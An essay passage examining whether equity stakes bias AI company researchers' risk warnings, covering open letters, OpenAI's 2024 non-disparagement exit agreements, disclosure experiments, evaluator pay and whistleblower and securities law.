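Hubinger agreed with Coxon in public and kept his job. In one respect he risked much less than Coxon, because Anthropic's chief executive had been warning about catastrophe for years, and an employee who said the same was hardly defying him. Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* reports that Hubinger also said he thought Anthropic was "trying its best" and that the risk from present models was low. A customer could find both remarks reassuring.

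But Hubinger also wrote that the company had no plan yet for making a superintelligent system safe and was "not clearly on track to" have one, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He leads the team responsible for much of that work, and he made this less flattering remark about two months before his employer sold shares to the public. People rarely admit that their own project is behind schedule unless they believe it, so his remark is credible even if he ultimately lost nothing by making it.

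The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has far more supporters. By 29 July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it, and the number later passed 1,300. The signatories described "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research.

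Most of the employees who signed probably risked little. Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic founders signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI said that it agreed with potentially pacing development, and Anthropic was "glad to see broad agreement", according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. An Anthropic engineer who signed alongside her chief executive was not risking her job. Someone at Meta, which declined to comment, may have risked slightly more.

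The request was also compatible with owning shares. If one company slows down alone, its rivals overtake it and its shares fall, but if all of them slow down together, each can keep its place. An employee could therefore want a coordinated slowdown both because she fears a catastrophe and because it would cost her less than if her company slowed down alone.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), Mowshowitz took the letter as unmistakable evidence that many employees are terrified of what may happen next. He also praised its wording because people could sign without sharing a particular view of the danger or thinking that the time to slow down had come. But that wording weakens the evidence, because readers can infer less about any one signatory when a text accommodates more views. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported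 that Danny Sawyer of Google, for instance, thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

The July copy of the letter included 76 comments from signatories, which are more informative than the signatures. In one, Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", which goes well beyond what his employer had endorsed. The letter shows that more than a thousand AI employees are concerned enough about losing control to say so under their own names. It can't show how many of them expect a catastrophe, or how many would speak up if it meant losing their shares.

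### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics think that people who warn about AI are really advertising it. In The Atlantic's *AI Doomerism Is a Decoy* (2023), the linguist Emily Bender said of talk about extinction, "It makes the product seem more powerful". The magazine also charged that such warnings distract from the harm AI products already do, and protect companies from blame because the companies can say they asked for regulation.

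The charge returned in 2026, when Anthropic was preparing to list its shares. A columnist argued in Dagens PS's *Domedagen är AI-branschens bästa säljargument* ("Doomsday is the AI industry's best sales pitch") that Hubinger, whose employer was about to go public, had put a precise figure, 10%, on something nobody can measure. The columnist compared the figure to analysts' price targets, which are usually wrong, and hinted that Coxon's thread had spread too fast to be spontaneous, but offered no evidence that anyone had paid to promote it. But Hubinger had written "greater than 10%", which is a rough lower bound.

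Powerful people with other interests have dismissed the warnings too. Donald Trump called them "a hoax", and Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, called them a "distraction", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*. Huang has a conflict of interest as well, because Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use.

Critics are right that a frightening claim can make a product look more impressive. Saying that a technology could overpower humanity implies that it will be extremely capable, and investors pay for capability. The Business Times noted in *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) that, despite the warnings, Anthropic's shares rose 17% above their offer price when they began trading.

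The rise doesn't show that the warnings attracted investors. The Business Times pointed out that buying the shares makes sense either way, because investors profit if the fears are overblown and lose everything anyway if the fears are right. In Channel 4 News' *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, the investor Paul Kedrosky said he thought people were buying out of fear that this was their last chance to make money before things got worse. Neither explanation requires anyone at Anthropic to have used the danger as a sales pitch.

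Warnings may also cost companies money. Days after Coxon's post, Sam Altman said it would be unwise for OpenAI to go public in 2026 and gave growing safety concerns as the main reason. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026) left open whether the post caused the delay or only prompted him to announce a delay he had already planned.

The charge that warnings are marketing also conflicts with the worry that equity keeps researchers quiet, although each could be true of different warnings. Shareholders have a reason to exaggerate warnings that raise the share price, while warnings that lower it are poor marketing. "Our next model may be powerful enough to threaten humanity" could impress an investor, whereas "our model failed a safety test and we are releasing it on Friday" would not. As a rough rule, a warning deserves less trust when it mainly describes how powerful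 the company's technology is, and more when it describes what the company has failed to do.

A warning may be true even if someone gives it for money. The 5% figure in the 2022 survey could be badly wrong, but marketing is not a good explanation for it. The survey took place before the release of ChatGPT, when most respondents had no shares in a frontier developer to promote.

### Does declaring the conflict help?

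A researcher who declares her shares gives people a chance to discount what she says. In one well-known experiment, this made things worse.

In "The Dirt on Coming Clean" (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked participants to guess the value of the coins in a jar. They saw the jar briefly and from a distance, and each received advice from someone who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate. Others earned more if the guess was high, and half of the people they advised knew this.

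Advisers who gained from accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those who gained from high guesses suggested about $20 when the guessers didn't know about this incentive and about $24 when they did. Guessers who knew discounted the advice too little, so their average guess rose from about $17 to about $18 and they earned less. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers exaggerated more after disclosure partly to make up for the expected discount, and partly because they felt free to mislead people who had been told about the incentive.

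By analogy, a researcher who mentions her shares might feel entitled to describe her company's models as safer than she thinks they are. But the coin advisers were anonymous, gave advice about trivial sums and faced no consequences for misleading people. A named researcher has a reputation to protect, and other experts can check much of what she says.

Later experiments were more encouraging. In "Nothing to Declare" (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Many who would have to disclose the conflict declined it, and so gave better advice. Disclosure may therefore do more good before someone accepts equity than afterward. If every researcher who assessed a model's safety had to publish their equity holdings, some might ask to be paid in cash instead.

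Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in "The Burden of Disclosure" (2013) that people trusted an adviser less after he revealed a conflict, but felt more pressure to follow his advice, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decide in private. Someone who reads a researcher's warning in a newspaper can ignore it without offending her, so the pressure matters more in meetings with officials or journalists.

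Some conflicts of interest would remain even if a researcher gave up her shares. Holden Karnofsky, a prominent funder of work on AI risk, is married to Anthropic's president, who owns equity in the company. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), he argued that giving up the equity would make little difference, because nobody could regard him as impartial while he was married to her. Similarly, a researcher with no shares may still want to protect her friends, her salary or the importance of her life's work.

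### Paying risk evaluators in cash

A company could reduce the problem by giving cash instead of equity to the people who judge whether its models are safe. One of Carlsmith's readers made this argument to him when he joined Anthropic, where his work would include assessing the character the company gives Claude. The reader wrote that anyone taking such a job should make sure she would not "personally stand to lose huge sums of money" if she found further training unsafe.

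A larger stake may instead make a warning more credible, because the warning is then a costly signal. If an evaluator with $8.5 million in equity says that the company must not release its new model, everyone can see that she is arguing against her own interest. Her colleagues may also listen more readily to someone who shares their financial stake than to an outsider they suspect of belonging to a rival camp. An evaluator on a flat salary loses nothing by objecting, so managers could find her easier to ignore.

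The reply is right about objections, but it does not cover cases where the evaluator stays silent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of new models are unsafe. An evaluator paid in cash objects to 80% of the unsafe ones and, by mistake, to 10% of the safe ones. An evaluator with equity is more reluctant, and objects to 40% of the unsafe ones and 1% of the safe ones.

| | Evaluator paid in cash | Evaluator with equity |
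|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models she objects to, out of 20 in every 100 | 16 | 8 |
| Safe models she objects to, out of 80 in every 100 | 8 | about 1 |
| Chance that a model is unsafe if she objects | 67% | 91% |
| Chance that a model is unsafe if she says nothing | 5% | 13% |

The evaluator with equity is more believable when she objects, but she misses 12 unsafe models, while her colleague paid in cash misses 4. Her silence is also less reassuring. If a missed danger could kill many people and a false alarm only delays a product, paying evaluators in cash is clearly better. This result depends on how strongly equity discourages objections. If equity lowered the share of unsafe models she objects to only from 80% to 75%, her more credible objections might be worth the extra misses. The fraud studies are not enough to determine whether the real effect is that small or closer to the one assumed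 here.

An evaluator's credibility with her managers will make some difference as long as companies write their own release rules and can revise them, and test results often need interpretation. One could object that this kind of credibility shouldn't matter, because a well-run company would decide in advance which test results rule out a release and follow that rule however much the evaluator had to lose.

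The other objection is cost. Anthropic's stock-based pay came to roughly $210,000 per employee in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, replacing it with cash would cost about $4.4 billion a year for the whole workforce, but about $42 million for 50 evaluators. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in one offering, so it can afford the smaller sum.

Paying evaluators fairly is harder. If they receive cash equal to the value of an equity grant on the day it is made, their pay does not rise with the share price, and someone who took cash instead of options in 2024 would have missed an enormous gain. If evaluators expect to earn much less than colleagues who make the models more capable, good researchers will avoid the job. The company would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator, which is easy for a testing team but difficult for the executives who make the final decision and usually hold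 the most equity.

An employee who plans to give her shares to charity might do a great deal of good with them. That is a reason to hold the shares, but it doesn't make her a better judge of whether a model is safe. She may be as reluctant to lose money she has promised to a cause she loves as money she planned to keep.

### What bias does to the duty

A large equity stake may make a researcher a worse judge of the danger, but the people in danger need the truth from her as much as they did before. Her position is similar to that of a driver who has been drinking. The driver still has a duty not to hit pedestrians, even though she can no longer judge distances well, and her condition gives her a second duty, to let someone else drive.

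A researcher with a stake in the company can't always leave the judgment to someone else, since she may be the only person who saw a result. To guard against her own bias, she could write down before a test begins which result would make her speak publicly, and give a copy to someone with no stake in the company. She could also ask that person to read the results first. Babcock and Loewenstein's work suggests that she should write out the best case against her own view, and that reminding herself to be objective will probably achieve little.

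Bias interferes most with a researcher's duty to share her estimate of the risk. If her stake has led her to sincerely believe that the risk is tiny, she can't honestly announce that it is large. She may deserve blame for not questioning such a convenient belief, but she would not be lying if she called the models safe.

A researcher with shares in an AI company can publish a test result whatever she thinks it means, so neither her bias nor her poor credibility is a good reason to withhold it. If she tells the public only whether she is worried, they have to guess how much her shares have influenced her.

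## Can a company make equity depend on silence?

Equity can discourage a researcher from speaking even if nobody asks her to keep quiet. A company can also use a contract to make her silence a condition of keeping the equity. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing staff that they would lose equity they had already earned unless they signed an agreement that barred them from disparaging the company.

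### OpenAI's exit papers

At the time, OpenAI's staff held equity in the form of "units". In a standard exit letter, OpenAI (2024) told a departing employee that her units would stop vesting on her last day, and that she had 60 days to sign a "release of claims" if she wanted to keep the vested ones. A release of claims is ordinarily a promise not to sue. This one also contained the following terms:

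- She must not make disparaging statements about OpenAI to anyone "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The clause had no end date.
- She must keep the terms of the agreement secret forever, except from her lawyer, her tax adviser and her immediate family.
- She must keep the company's proprietary information confidential, which covered its policies, staffing and forecasts as well as its trade secrets.
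- If she broke these promises, OpenAI could recover the equity and its legal costs from her.

The agreement let her give information, including warnings of danger, to any state or federal agency, but she waived any money that an agency might recover for her. She could not tell a newspaper that the company was reckless, or even explain why she had no comment.

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed the terms in mid-May 2024. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her finding that the terms barred people from criticizing OpenAI "for the rest of their lives". Piper also reported that some staff had only seven days to sign, and that OpenAI claimed the power to exclude former employees from the share sales that let them turn equity into cash. A California employment lawyer called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual", according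 to Business Insider.

Sam Altman apologized on 18 May, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI these powers. His signature shows that the terms were official policy, but it doesn't prove that he knew about them, since a chief executive may sign papers without reading every clause.

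On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers and to release former staff from it, unless the company had also agreed not to disparage them, according to NBC Los Angeles. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that this released most former employees. The change did not let them share confidential information.

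### What Kokotajlo was prepared to lose

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast AI progress for OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He refused to sign the exit agreement. He was prepared to forfeit all his vested equity, worth about $1.7 million, according to a *New York Times* report carried by the NZ Herald. TIME later put the figure at about $2 million.

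In an online discussion started by simeon_c, Kokotajlo estimated that the equity made up at least 85% of what his family would have had with it. If the equity was worth $1.7 million and made up 85%, they would have had about $2 million with it and $300,000 without it. Mills reported that Jacob Coxon, by contrast, left Anthropic before any of his equity had vested.

Because of OpenAI's reversal, Kokotajlo did not have to forfeit his units. His refusal is still good evidence of sincerity, because he expected to lose them when he refused. He wrote that he wanted to be able to criticize the company in future, though he was not yet sure what he would say.

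Refusing to sign left him free to give his opinion, but a confidentiality agreement from when he joined still bound him. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that he made only one specific complaint in the *Times* report. He said that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India without approval from a joint safety board. Some OpenAI staff believed this version contained an unreleased model, but Microsoft denied that the test used any OpenAI model. Platformer suggested that the charges seemed thin because agreements with the company prevented people from saying more.

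### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former AI company employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

The signatories wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and know a great deal about the dangers of their systems that the public does not. They argued that until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

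1. **No ban on criticism.** A company will not use an agreement to stop people from criticizing it over risks, or punish critics by interfering with any "vested economic benefit".
2. **An anonymous channel.** Current and former employees can raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
3. **Open criticism.** They can also raise concerns with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
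4. **No retaliation after other channels fail.** A company will not punish people who publish confidential information about risks once other processes have failed.

Under the fourth principle, the signatories agreed that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should use an adequate anonymous channel first if one exists. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer who signed, separates trade secrets, which could help a competitor copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions and details of safety measures that give the company no competitive advantage.

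The first principle covers only vested benefits, so a company could comply with it and still dismiss a critic like Owen, the imaginary employee with $8.5 million in unvested equity. The fourth principle's ban on retaliation might help him, however, if he published evidence as a last resort.

The letter's signatories asked for a right to warn, though the letter is sometimes treated as support for a duty. Their claim about financial incentives concerned companies, and they did not argue that employees owe the public anything because they own shares. Their point about inside knowledge could support a duty to warn, but not one based on profit.

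### Can a promise cancel the duty?

Suppose a researcher knows that a dangerous model failed a safety test, but she promised to stay silent in return for equity. She has some reason to keep her word. The company may have shown her the result only because it trusted her to keep it secret. If employees published whatever they considered important, managers would probably share test results with fewer people, so fewer could warn anyone. Confidentiality also protects customer data and technical details that could help someone build a weapon.

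A commenter in the discussion about Kokotajlo had signed at least three ordinary confidentiality agreements with OpenAI and defended them as reasonable on similar grounds, because they left people free to discuss anything they learned in other ways. The commenter thought non-disparagement agreements were much worse, especially secret ones. Another replied that confidentiality agreements also silence people in practice, because employees who are unsure of the legal limits tend to say nothing.

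However, a promise to one person doesn't cancel a duty to another. Suppose a builder finds a gas leak in a block of flats and promises the landlord, for a fee, not to mention it. The tenants never agreed to this, so if he owed them a warning before the promise, he still owes them one. Likewise, a researcher who owes the public a warning still owes it after agreeing with her employer to stay silent.

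The Supreme Court of California weighed confidentiality against danger in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the patient, but nobody warned the woman, and the patient killed her two months later. The court wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," and held that a therapist in this position must take reasonable steps to protect the person in danger.

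The comparison with AI is limited because the patient had threatened a particular person, while a researcher may fear a harm to everyone that is years away and may never happen. The court also required only reasonable steps. If telling a regulator in confidence would stop a dangerous release, a researcher can protect the public and keep most of her promise. Her case for going public is stronger if the regulator has no power to act or ignores her.

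A promise to stay silent can outweigh a weak duty to warn. If an employee only wants to repeat a general fear that hundreds of others have already expressed, her promise to her employer may be a good enough reason not to. But it would be a poor reason to hide a failed test when lives could be at stake.

A promise made under threat also has less moral force than one made freely for a fair price. OpenAI offered departing staff nothing new, only the chance to keep equity they had already earned. Its exit letter cited a clause in their original grant agreements, so the company could argue that they had accepted the condition when they joined. But that clause, as the letter described it, required a release of claims, and few people would expect this to include a lifelong ban on criticism.

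Suppose instead that a company offers a departing engineer an extra $500,000 in shares for her silence, and she accepts. If she later reveals a hidden danger, the company can fairly ask for the shares back, and returning them would settle her debt to the company. But wanting to keep the shares could not justify hiding the danger from the public.

Profit also gives the strongest support for a duty to disclose in this case. An ordinary shareholder may gain nothing by keeping quiet, but the engineer's $500,000 is a payment for keeping other people ignorant. If she hides a serious danger to them, she gains directly from their inability to protect themselves.

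A former employee who has promised to stay silent should at least tell people about the promise. They may take her silence as a sign that she saw nothing alarming, and a secret agreement makes that inference unreliable. One commenter suggested that people publicly list the confidentiality agreements they have signed and roughly what each one covers. Anyone who signed OpenAI's exit agreement would have broken it by doing so.

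### Who can a whistleblower tell?

The law protects employees more when they report a danger to the authorities than when they tell the public. Much of what worries AI researchers is legal, and Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar who represented the *Right to Warn* group for free, pointed out that traditional whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal activity.

California partly closed this gap with SB 53, a frontier AI law enacted on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53*. The law's whistleblower section, which FindLaw reproduces as of 1 January 2026, bars frontier developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The section protects reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. It does not mention journalists,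 the public or equity.

Its scope is narrow in other ways too, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains:

- **People.** Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents can use the protection for catastrophic risks. All employees can report violations of the law, such as a false public statement about these risks by a large developer. The law leaves out contractors.
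- **Risks.** A catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes that an AI system commits without meaningful human oversight, or a system that escapes control.
- **Penalties.** The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for each violation.

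That fine is about 0.1% of Owen's unvested equity, so it would hardly deter a company from dismissing him. A lawsuit could cost the company more. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. She could ask the court to include lost vesting in her damages, but the section does not guarantee that she would recover it.

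SB 53 would probably not have prevented OpenAI's exit agreement. The agreement already allowed reports to government agencies but prohibited public criticism, which SB 53 does not protect.

On 15 May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Congress. The bill would protect employees and independent contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations to their company, regulators, the Justice Department or Congress, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. It would not protect someone who went straight to the public. A dismissed whistleblower could receive double her lost pay and get her job back, which would let her equity resume vesting.

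The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) praise most of it in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* but warn that it could fail to protect employees who report violations of state AI laws and evaluators whom companies hire to test their models. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), a discussion draft of a broader federal law, also has a section against retaliation.

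In 2011, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets, adopted Rule 21F-17. The rule prohibits anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It applies to private companies too. In 2023, the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its exit agreements made staff give up whistleblower rewards. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements under the same rule. The rule covers only communication with the SEC, so it would not help someone who posted a warning online.

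European law goes further. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders and former staff who learn of a breach through their work. They can go public if they have reported the breach to an authority and the authority has not taken appropriate action in time, usually within three months. They can go public immediately if they reasonably believe the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public, such as a risk of irreversible damage.

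The directive forbids every form of retaliation and doesn't let employers remove these rights by contract. It doesn't mention unvested equity, although losing that equity because of a protected disclosure could count as a financial loss. It applies only to breaches of the law, so it doesn't protect an employee who believes that a fully compliant company is endangering the world. It is unclear how far the directive protects someone who works for a US company in San Francisco.

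| Law | Status in December 2026 | Does it protect speaking to the public? | Does it protect unvested equity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | No | Not explicitly, but a court might award damages |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill, not yet law | No | Not explicitly, but reinstatement would help |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | In force | No | No, although a related law offers double back pay |
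| EU Whistleblower Directive | In force for breaches of the AI Act | Yes, under certain conditions | Not explicitly, but it bans all retaliation |

### What changes when the company goes public

A stock-market listing brings new restrictions on what a company can say. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, a company that plans to sell shares must make its case to investors mainly through its registration document. The rule also covers people who speak for the company, and breaking it can delay the sale or entitle buyers to their money back. In 2004, *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company listed, and Google had to add the text to its registration document.

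Companies often respond by telling all staff to say nothing. This usually restricts someone who wants to warn the public more than the law does. The rule is meant to stop companies from stirring up demand for their shares, so an employee's personal post about the dangers of AI is much less likely to break it than a post praising the company's prospects. Companies usually stay cautious for 25 days after a listing, which for Anthropic means until mid-December 2026.

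Staff also face periods when they cannot sell. The staged sales at Anthropic are one example, and most listed companies stop employees from trading in the weeks before they publish results. These restrictions don't stop staff from speaking. Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026, publicly called the frontier developers overvalued while he held about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until after the company's listing. He thought the valuation could plausibly fall by 50%, which would cost him about $350,000 (Roytburg, 2026, *‘I’m just stuck’*). His warning concerned the share price rather than safety, but it shows that someone can criticize a company while still locked into its shares. He is also more credible because he couldn't have sold first.

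Insider-trading law matters more to someone with evidence of a hidden danger. An employee who has important information that investors lack must make it public before she trades or not trade. Suppose she owns 10,000 Anthropic shares at $120 each and knows about a failed safety test that will cut the price by 10% when it becomes public.

- If she sells first, she avoids a loss of $120,000. A court can make her give up that amount and pay a penalty of up to three times as much, another $360,000, and she could go to prison.
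- If she publishes the result and keeps her shares, she loses $120,000 on paper but has not traded on the information. She may still have broken her confidentiality agreement.
- If she says nothing and doesn't trade, she complies with insider-trading law.

This law therefore gives her no duty to warn anyone. It only stops her from using the secret to trade at other investors' expense.

She may also wonder whether she can safely give the result to a journalist or an outside expert, who might pass it to someone who trades on it. The US Supreme Court considered a similar case in *Dirks v. SEC* (1983). Ronald Secrist, a former officer of an insurance company, told the analyst Raymond Dirks about a huge fraud there and urged him to expose it. While investigating, Dirks told clients about the fraud, and they sold more than $16 million of the company's securities. The court held that Dirks had not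 broken the law, because Secrist had wanted to expose the fraud and had gained nothing by telling him. A researcher who reveals a danger for the public's sake should be in a similar position to Secrist, but one who sells the same evidence to a hedge fund would not be.

A listing can also strengthen an employee's position. If a listed company tells investors that its safeguards work when it knows that they don't, it may be committing securities fraud, which an employee can report to the SEC. US law protects employees of listed companies who report such fraud to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. But in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California held that this protection did not extend to two auditors who had spoken to a newspaper.

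The SEC also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. On a $100 million penalty, that would be $10 million to $30 million, more than Owen stands to lose in unvested equity. The reward could outweigh her financial incentive to stay silent, but only if the company has misled investors, and she can earn it without telling the public.

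The trading plans that most of Anthropic's staff must use create a subtler temptation. Such a plan can protect an employee from insider trading liability if she set it up before she learned of a failed test. But she might be tempted to hold back the result until her scheduled sales have gone through at the higher price. US rules require her to act in good faith throughout the plan, so she could lose that protection by delaying. The delay would also leave the public exposed to the danger for longer.
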